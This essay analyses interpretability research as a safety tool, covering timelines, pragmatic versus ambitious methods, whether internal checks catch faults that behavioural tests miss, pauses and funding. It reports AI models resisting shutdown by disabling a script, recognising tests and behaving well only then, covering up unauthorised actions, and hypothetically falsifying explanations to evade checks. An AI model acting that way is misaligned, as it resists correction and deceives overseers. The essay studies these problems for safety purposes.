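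Lindsey cites two pieces of evidence that this protection is weakening. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that reading GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for catching bad behaviour than reading GPT-5.6 Sol's. Neither finding shows that a model is hiding anything. But both companies have seen the same change in a more capable model, and if the explanation in terms of silent steps is right, we should expect more of it.

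This means the tools will be needed sooner. While the text is informative, an internal tool can miss a lot without much harm, because another method is likely to catch what it misses. If the text becomes uninformative, the same tool has to catch most problems itself, and Lindsey gives this as a reason why white-box monitoring has become more urgent.

The tools may also take longer to develop as models write less about their plans. Researchers often check a probe against what a model wrote about its plans, although this is a weak check. With less of this writing, they will have fewer labelled examples of any kind and less to compare a suspicious reading with.

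### More researchers and more money

The middle of Amodei's range for when the tools will be ready is about five and a half years away. To have them two years sooner, the field would have to work more than one and a half times as fast from now on. Hiring can help with the many tasks that people can do in parallel, such as testing tools on different models. It helps less where each step depends on the last, or where researchers have to wait for a company to train the next model.

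Aiming for less complete tools may save more time than hiring more researchers. Anthropic's interpretability team now favours work that could pay off by June 2028, well before Amodei's range begins. It has in effect accepted this limit to have tools sooner, which makes sense if its members think the tools may be needed before 2030.

### Letting AI do the research

AI systems could speed up interpretability much more than new recruits could. Agents already describe millions of neurons. But research also requires deciding which explanations are worth testing and what would count as a good test, and AI is weaker at that. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of training-run monitoring tasks but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*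 (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The newest models had nonetheless reached "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Designing a test for a hidden fault is similar work, so this weakness may not last long.

Even AI that is very good at research might not make the tools ready in time. Suppose the tools need five more years of work at today's speed and dangerous AI needs three. If AI doubles the speed of both, the tools take two and a half years and dangerous AI takes one and a half, so the tools are still a year late. To be ready in time, interpretability would have to speed up at least 5/3 times as much as the development of dangerous AI. Companies can influence this ratio by deciding how much computing power each kind of research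 gets. Doubling both speeds does halve the gap, so a one-year pause in building stronger models would be enough instead of a two-year one.

People would also have to be able to trust the findings. Anyone can check a mathematical proof, and a computer can check one written in a formal language. OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. An explanation of a neural network has no equivalent check. In the Hugging Face investigation, the outside investigators had so much evidence that they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents".

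Sampling works well for catching honest mistakes. If people check 50 of 1,000 AI-written explanations at random and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 60 of the 1,000 are wrong. Sampling is much less reliable against a deceptive AI, which needs to falsify only the explanation that would expose it, because the sample has a 95% chance of missing that one.

It is safer to ask AIs that do research for results that people can check without trusting the AIs. If an AI claims that a direction represents an intention to deceive, people can steer the model along that direction and see whether the predicted change occurs. If it builds a new auditing tool, people can try the tool on models with secretly planted faults. These checks share the weaknesses of other tests that use planted faults, but a deceptive AI would find them harder to get around than a review of its written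 arguments.

Christiano told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and that the hope is for AI systems to find a solution while they are rapidly improving one another. If AI systems are to find the solution, the most important interpretability research may be the work that lets people check the systems doing the rest of the research. The tools for checking them would have to be ready before AI takes over most of the research, which is earlier than either date in the toy model.

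### Slowing down

In the toy model, a one-year delay would raise the tools' chance of coming first from 15% to 27%, and some senior people in the industry now want development to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in September 2026 for companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to make safety rules mandatory, on the same weekend that OpenAI explained how AI was speeding up its research (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Anthropic warns in its Roadmap that "speed itself could become an important risk factor", and gives this as its reason for promising policy options on the pace of development in January.

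There is a good case for pausing AI development later instead of now. A year's pause today would give researchers a year of interpretability work on today's models. If AI assistance had doubled their speed by 2028, a year's pause then would give them two years' worth of work at today's speed, on models much closer to the dangerous ones.

Christiano replies that a late pause may not hold. If a company stops after building a very powerful model, someone may steal the model or the methods behind it and continue the work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. Christiano therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their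 security, which he thinks will take at least months, and possibly 6 to 12 months.

The two arguments are compatible. Security makes a late pause possible. If a late pause would help interpretability more than an early one, a short delay now to improve security could be worthwhile even if no interpretability research happened during the delay. Christiano admits that few people share his view. He thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but he gives no sign that they do.

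Theft also undermines Amodei's proposal to use part of a national lead for interpretability. If a rival can copy the leading model, there is no lead to use, however well export controls limit the rival's supply of chips. Without theft, a country with a two-year lead could use one year of it, which would give the tools a 27% chance of being ready in time in the toy model. Using both years would raise that chance to 42% but leave the country with no lead.

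### What else has to go right

The tools will help only if they are ready in time, they work on the model that exists by then, the right people can use them, and someone acts on the results.

Researchers can test a tool only on models that already exist, so gradual progress helps. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, a tool that worked on the last one will probably work on the next, and researchers can fix small failures as they appear. But if a method took six months to adapt to a new model, the time horizon of the best models would have tripled by the time it was ready, at the current rate measured by METR.

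Whether progress stays even this gradual depends on how much AI improvements speed up further improvements. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into three steps: better models do more research labour, that labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, he thought the first step was much stronger than he had believed. The second was less certain, because research also requires computing power for experiments, and a shortage could still slow the whole loop. He concluded that full automation of AI research was clearly closer, but he was only moderately more confident that it would set off an explosive acceleration. A shortage of computing power for experiments would give interpretability researchers more time, but it would also limit their own experiments.

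A new architecture could set the tools back even if progress were gradual. Probes and steering would be the easiest to transfer, because they need little more than activations and some labelled examples. Circuit tracing would be harder, because researchers designed it around a transformer's MLPs and attention patterns. The Jacobian lens would be somewhere in between. Even the improved J++ version uses a single linear map at each layer. If developers built a model that ran its activations through the same layers many times before writing a word, a layer might do a different job on each pass, and researchers would probably need a separate map for every pass. This design would also let the model reason for longer without writing, so its text would become less informative just as the internal tools needed rebuilding. In the toy model, losing a year to rebuilding has the same effect as needing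 the tools a year earlier, and cuts the chance that they are ready in time from 15% to 7%.

Even tools that fit the architecture help only people who can run them. A company can always inspect its own model, but an outside auditor needs permission, and the public needs the auditor to be free to report what it finds. METR had unusually deep access at Anthropic and could publish its main conclusions, but not most of the evidence it considered most important. Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support evaluators who work inside AI companies. Anyone can inspect an open-weight model, but people can also run it without doing so, and the developer can't recall the copies if an auditor finds something alarming.

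Developers must also be willing to stop when the tools find a problem, and the record on this is mixed. OpenAI slowed its most advanced training to strengthen its security after the Hugging Face attack, but in that case a real company had been attacked and the agents' written reasoning showed that they knew what they were doing. A probe reading without that kind of supporting evidence would be much easier to dismiss. No developer appears to have publicly held back a frontier model based only on evidence from the model's internals.

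Anthropic has also given itself more room to continue. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objected that the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) records Amodei's reply that the company needed the flexibility. Amodei also listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying Mythos, and argued that it can raise standards across the industry better by staying at the frontier. If he is right, Anthropic would lose some of that influence by stopping alone. Its willingness to act on a worrying scan will therefore depend partly on whether it expects competitors to stop too.

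### Some possible futures

The two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, start from the same evidence. A fictional company uses AI to automate its research, and within months it has a model that does most of its reasoning in its internal activations rather than in text. Behavioural tests and interpretability probes suggest that the model may be working against the company, but the evidence is circumstantial. In one ending, a committee decides to keep using the model, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee slows down, researchers confirm the deception, and the company builds successors that reason in readable English. The deceptive model also turns out to have largely solved interpretability and hidden its results, which is the risk of letting AI do the research.

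The scenario is fiction, so it can't show how likely any of this is, but it illustrates how much could depend on willingness to act. The tools are imperfect in both endings. In the second, the committee saves people by treating an ambiguous warning as a reason to stop and look harder.

The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is at the other extreme. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new technology slowly. Their argument is more about how quickly AI is adopted than how capable it is, so fast progress on benchmarks alone doesn't refute it. If they are right, interpretability would probably have time to mature, but safety would depend less on it because people would have many chances to notice and correct problems.

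| Future | Time for the tools to mature | Condition that matters most | What interpretability achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, first ending | Months | Nobody acts on the warning | Raises an alarm that people ignore |
| *AI 2027*, second ending | Months, then a slowdown | The committee stops on weak evidence | Helps to start the slowdown that saves people |
| Christiano's one-in-three case | About a year | No slowdown, and weak security | Too little, unless current tools happen to be enough |
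| A secure pause of two years or more | Several years | Architectures stay familiar, and researchers keep their access | Has its best chance of being decisive |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Decades | People can correct mistakes as they go | Works well, but is one safeguard among many |

The pause in the fourth row could come from a treaty, an agreement between companies or a national lead that nobody steals. The full MRI would make the most difference in this scenario, but interpretability researchers can't bring about a pause by themselves. They could make one more likely if the imperfect tools of the next two years produced a warning clear enough to convince the people who can arrange it.

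## If full understanding is out of reach, how much is partial understanding worth?

Two of the leading interpretability teams no longer treat full understanding as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced this change on December 1, 2025, and Anthropic's team did the same a year later. Both are betting that tools that explain only part of a model can still make it safer. The value of these tools depends mostly on whether they catch problems that other checks miss.

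### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Ambitious interpretability aims for a complete account of a model's mechanisms. The DeepMind team used to pursue it but now prefers pragmatic interpretability, where the test is whether the work helps with a specific safety task today.

Slow progress was one reason. Dictionaries of features still left large errors, which showed no sign of disappearing. Self-repair made experiments hard to interpret, because when researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts often take over its work, making the first part look less important than it is. Most techniques also worked poorly on the behaviour that matters most today, where a large model reasons at length and uses other software as it does so.

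Models had also become better subjects for studying evaluation awareness. Researchers had speculated about it for years, but models showed only slight signs of it before 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised its tests so often that Anthropic could study the problem directly.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described a mistake he didn't want to repeat. In the first half of 2024, his team tried to make sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately. The scores improved, but he learned little because nobody knew how accurate an autoencoder had to be to be useful. The team learned much more once it tried the autoencoders on practical tasks.

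### Proxy tasks, and simple methods first

The team now ties its projects to a "North Star" and a proxy task. The North Star is an intermediate step towards safe AI, usually one that researchers can't study yet, such as finding hidden goals in future models. The proxy task is something they can try today, such as finding a goal that colleagues have planted in a current model.

One project addressed cases where every training example contains a misleading cue that developers can't remove, such as a hint that the model is in a training environment. The proxy task was to stop a model from learning the cue without changing the data. Several methods failed. The one that worked deleted the directions for the unwanted concept from the model's activations during training. It could also prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave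 much more widely.

A proxy task can also mislead. For example, a lie detector might do well on a benchmark only because the models in it write down their plans to lie. The team therefore wants researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed on the proxy without achieving the real goal.

Its other rule is to try the simplest methods first, including black-box ones. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems on a computer. It learned that the computer would shut down before it could finish, and that it could disable the script responsible. It sometimes disabled the script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's chain of thought and found that the model was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they didn't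 go on to examine the model's internals.

The simple method worked because the chain of thought was informative, and it may be less informative in newer models. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. The DeepMind team couldn't investigate because it had no access to those models.

### Anthropic's new priorities

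On December 3, 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had shifted substantially over the previous year, from a long-term effort to understand models fully towards research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. DeepMind's team had stressed its disappointment with the old approach, but Lindsey puts more weight on demand for the new one.

Some of this demand arises because models' written reasoning is becoming less useful, and some comes from incidents. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do, and Anthropic's team has worked hard to find out why. One investigation concerned an incident during cybersecurity testing by the UK AI Security Institute. Investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation influenced the decision. The team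 also wants to predict how a given kind of training will affect a model's alignment.

The long-term agenda continues as basic research on how models think and generalise from their training. Lindsey describes it as studying a model at several levels of abstraction, so it no longer depends on first breaking everything down into small parts.

Some Anthropic researchers were still trying to read a whole network in August. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a single-layer transformer and broke it down into the direct connections between its tokens, features and outputs. Even with perfect features, many of these connections could be misleading. A model has to pass thousands of features through a much smaller list of numbers, so two features that never occur together can end up with a strong connection that does nothing useful.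 Someone reading the weights like a computer program would mistake it for part of the design. The researchers scored each connection by how much it affected the output and whether it helped, which is a first step towards removing the useless ones. Frontier models are vastly larger, which helps to explain why a team with urgent work would put the long-term project second.

### The case for ambition

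Leo Gao defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), four days after DeepMind's announcement. Gao worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models but was not writing on the company's behalf.

He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by making it print a few values at a time. Each experiment yields a little information, and the picture that builds up can be wrong. With a proper debugger, programmers can pause the program and look at everything, and they often discover false assumptions they hadn't noticed making. Such a complete view would matter most where two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model may or may not be scheming.

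He also expects deeper knowledge to last longer. If developers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working. Future AI may look very different from today's, and he thinks many pragmatic methods will certainly break at some point.

DeepMind complained that people doing ambitious research couldn't tell whether they were making progress, but Gao thinks they can. One measure is whether a model still works when its activations are replaced with ones simulated from written explanations. Goodfire's test, which replaced single neurons in this way, is a mild version. Another measure is whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these measures, so researchers have to use weaker versions and tighten them over time.

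Interpretability has made progress by the weaker measures. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, which have more than 1,500 channels in total. The explanation left out the MLPs. OpenAI's sparse models perform tasks of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day. The comparison unfairly favours the newer work, as Gao partly concedes, because OpenAI trained those models to be readable. He plans to produce a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and use what researchers learn from it to do the same for GPT-2.

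A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that full understanding makes sense as a goal, because a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Answering even one question about it with certainty would mean showing that nothing elsewhere in the model undermines the answer. If Gao would settle for good but incomplete arguments, the commenter saw little difference between Gao's approach and pragmatic work. Another commenter thought the two differed because pragmatic methods find a warning sign and then optimise against it, which teaches models to hide the sign, while deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause.

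### Can anyone plan a breakthrough?

Richard Ngo, who had defended interpretability as basic science in 2023, raised a broader objection in the discussion of Google DeepMind's post. He argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody can predict how they will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change, especially before developing them. He thought researchers who only consider plans likely to work within 10 years would miss such discoveries. He felt that much of the AI safety field had given up on solving the problem and settled for reducing it slightly.

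Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, so people who think small improvements could be enough should generally prefer them. The DeepMind team thinks Ngo's objection might be right, and its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven research to do. But the team believes that such research already attracts more people than it should, because researchers enjoy it. As a compromise, the team lets people follow their curiosity for about two weeks and then asks whether they have found anything they can test. They can carry on if they still have ideas. The team says this approach does amount to giving up on complete reverse-engineering, "in a strictly technical sense".

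Ngo's examples are all successes, and the curious people who found nothing are mostly forgotten. The successes were also slow. Darwin took about 20 years to publish his theory, longer than many people in this debate expect to have. But the best evidence for Ngo is the work on Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness, which is Google DeepMind's favourite example. It began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered a model towards thinking it was in real use. In another project, his colleagues spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?" before they found a direction in the activations that might help a model resist jailbreaks. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result, but not much help in reaching one. His team was also free to explore because it was among the first to see inside each new frontier model, where there was a lot to find.

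A 2026 essay, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that pragmatic researchers face bad incentives because they compare interpretability results with those of black-box methods, which take less work. Projects survive if they win that comparison, whether or not they produce any understanding. This is bad for science, but a developer who has to decide about a model next month should still use whichever method wins.

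### What a second check is worth

If a developer already runs behavioural tests, an internal check is worth only what it adds to them. Suppose that each misses 20% of serious faults. The share that gets past both is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If the checks fail independently, both miss 20% × 20%, or 4%, of faults. If the second check misses 60% of the faults that the first one missed, both miss 12%. So an internal tool with the same benchmark score could remove four-fifths of the remaining faults or only two-fifths.

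| Second check | Faults it misses overall | Faults it misses among those the first missed | Faults that get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Overlapping with the first | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Same blind spots as the first | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Much weaker, but independent | 50% | 50% | 10% |

A tool that misses half of all faults can therefore add more than one that misses a fifth of them.

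Two checks can easily miss the same faults, because some faults are harder to find by any method. Suppose that one fault in five is well hidden, and that each check misses 80% of those but only 5% of ordinary faults. Each check then misses 20% of all faults. Even if the checks are otherwise independent, 13% of faults get past both, and about 98% of those are well hidden. Two checks would catch nearly all the ordinary faults but miss most of the well-hidden deception.

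More checks also mean more false alarms. If two checks each wrongly flag 5% of safe models, and their errors are independent, nearly 10% of safe models will set off at least one alarm. Someone has to investigate each alarm.

The internal tool must also detect something real. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested so many places that some matched by chance and didn't correct for this. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that interpretability research has the same problem, since several popular methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. An auditor who tests 10,000 features that have no link with deception, and accepts any result with less than a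 5% probability of arising by chance, should expect about 500 false discoveries. Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating how uncertain it is, and testing it against definite alternatives.

### Do internal and behavioural checks miss different faults?

Some evidence suggests that internal checks can catch faults that behavioural tests miss. Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly in honeypot tests until Anthropic steered it away from recognising them as tests. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which internal features linked to emergent misalignment sometimes revealed the problem before behavioural tests did. In another study they describe, activations recorded before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned a model would be afterwards. Finding a fault early is useful, but if a behavioural test would have found it later, the internal check only saves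 time.

AuditBench provides less encouraging evidence. No tool of either kind helped much on the models that hid their behaviour best, as the example with well-hidden faults would lead us to expect. AuditBench also can't show how much the two kinds of check overlap, because agents with white-box tools could also chat with the model, and nobody knows what they would have found from the internals alone.

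Measuring the overlap in what the two methods miss would not be hard. One team would use only behavioural tests to search for faults planted in a set of models, and another would search the same models using only their internals. With 125 faulty models and a 20% miss rate, the behavioural team would miss about 25. If the internal team missed 15 of those 25, the true overlap would probably lie between 40% and 80%, which would rule out the two teams' misses being independent. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the real overlap could be higher.

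### Six ways to do the research

In their survey, Barez and colleagues try to answer whether understanding models makes them safer. They write that it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for addressing the failures that behavioural methods handle badly. The link from understanding to safety is still largely untested. They compare six directions research could take.

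| Orientation | Main aim | Time to impact | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Help with safety tasks now | Short | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | Explain the whole model | Long | Low | High |
| Developmental | Explain how abilities form in training | Long | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predict and shape what training produces | Medium | Medium | Unknown |
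| Introspective | Train models to explain themselves | Medium | High | Low |
| Automated | Let AI do the analysis | Short | Medium | Low |

These ratings are the judgements of Barez and colleagues, not measurements. Ambitious research is the only kind they rate highly against deception, but it is also slow and hard to scale. They must be assuming that it succeeds. The low rating for introspective research makes sense because a deceptive model can lie about itself.

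Unlike the rest, the "across time" approach could prevent a fault instead of finding it. In one study, researchers removed information about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such material. This works for dangerous knowledge, which developers can identify in advance, but it is less obvious what they would remove to prevent deception.

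The orientations can be combined, but Barez and colleagues don't say how much weight each should get. They call that an open, non-technical challenge.

### Where the money and access are going

Companies have begun to pay a lot for partial understanding. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke several times with Goodfire in the summer of 2026, while their staff were investigating how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. The reported price was at least four times Goodfire's valuation in its earlier funding round. Incidents had made people at OpenAI want explanations quickly, as they had at Anthropic.

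In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, OpenAI also named Goodfire as one of four organisations that will assess safety from within the company, alongside Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The arrangement gives an interpretability company a rare chance to test its tools on frontier models that outsiders can't inspect. But Goodfire is in an awkward position as an assessor, because Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, is one of its backers and OpenAI has considered buying it. A possible sale gives Goodfire a reason not to embarrass OpenAI, even if this never affects its findings.

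Access to frontier models can be harder to get than money. Google DeepMind's team says that working inside an AI company gives it frontier models, their training data and a lot of computing power. It thinks simple methods suit outsiders especially well because they need less of these resources. But outsiders can't examine the transcripts from a frontier model's training unless a company gives them access.

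### How to divide a budget

Ambitious research might reduce the risk of catastrophe a lot in a few futures, while pragmatic research might reduce it a little in many. Suppose that spending a whole budget on ambitious work would cut the risk by 10 percentage points in 5% of futures, that spending it all on pragmatic work would cut the risk by 1 point in 60% of futures, and that neither would have any effect in the rest. The average reduction would be 0.5 points for ambitious work and 0.6 points for pragmatic work.

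If every dollar did as much good as the last, the funder should spend everything on pragmatic work. But funders usually pick the best projects first, so returns diminish. A simple assumption is that benefit grows with the square root of spending, which means that a quarter of the money buys half of the benefit. If x is the share that goes to ambitious work, a is its average benefit and b is that of pragmatic work, then:

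total benefit = a√x + b√(1 − x)

The total benefit is largest when x = a² / (a² + b²). With the figures above, the funder should spend 41% of the budget on ambitious work. The total benefit is then 0.78 points, compared with 0.6 if the funder spends everything on pragmatic work.

| Futures in which ambitious work pays off | Its average benefit | Best share for ambitious work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 0.2 points | 10% |
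| 1 in 20 | 0.5 points | 41% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 point | 74% |

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The right row depends largely on timing. Ambitious work needs years of research, or AI agents good enough to do it faster, so a funder who expects the greatest danger before 2030 should use a row with lower probabilities than one who expects a long pause. DeepMind's team takes seriously the chance that advanced AI will arrive within two to five years of late 2025, so it particularly values work that would be useful in that time.

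These shares are for the whole field, and a single funder should look at what others already support. DeepMind's 2025 advice was about what the next researcher should do, and it thought then that most of the field wasn't pragmatic. Anthropic's team has since moved toward pragmatic work, and companies now have strong commercial reasons to pay for tools that explain incidents. A charity or government might therefore do more good by funding ambitious work, even if it thinks pragmatic work deserves the larger share overall. It can limit the risk by funding in stages, for instance by supporting the attempt at an interpretable GPT-1 and waiting for the result before funding anything bigger.

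The funder should also pay for the experiment on whether internal checks and behavioural tests miss the same faults, which would cost little compared with either programme. If internal checks catch most of what behavioural tests miss, even mediocre tools are very useful, and pragmatic work should get more money. If both miss the same well-hidden faults, improving today's tools will add little protection against deception, and there is a stronger case for funding deeper understanding.
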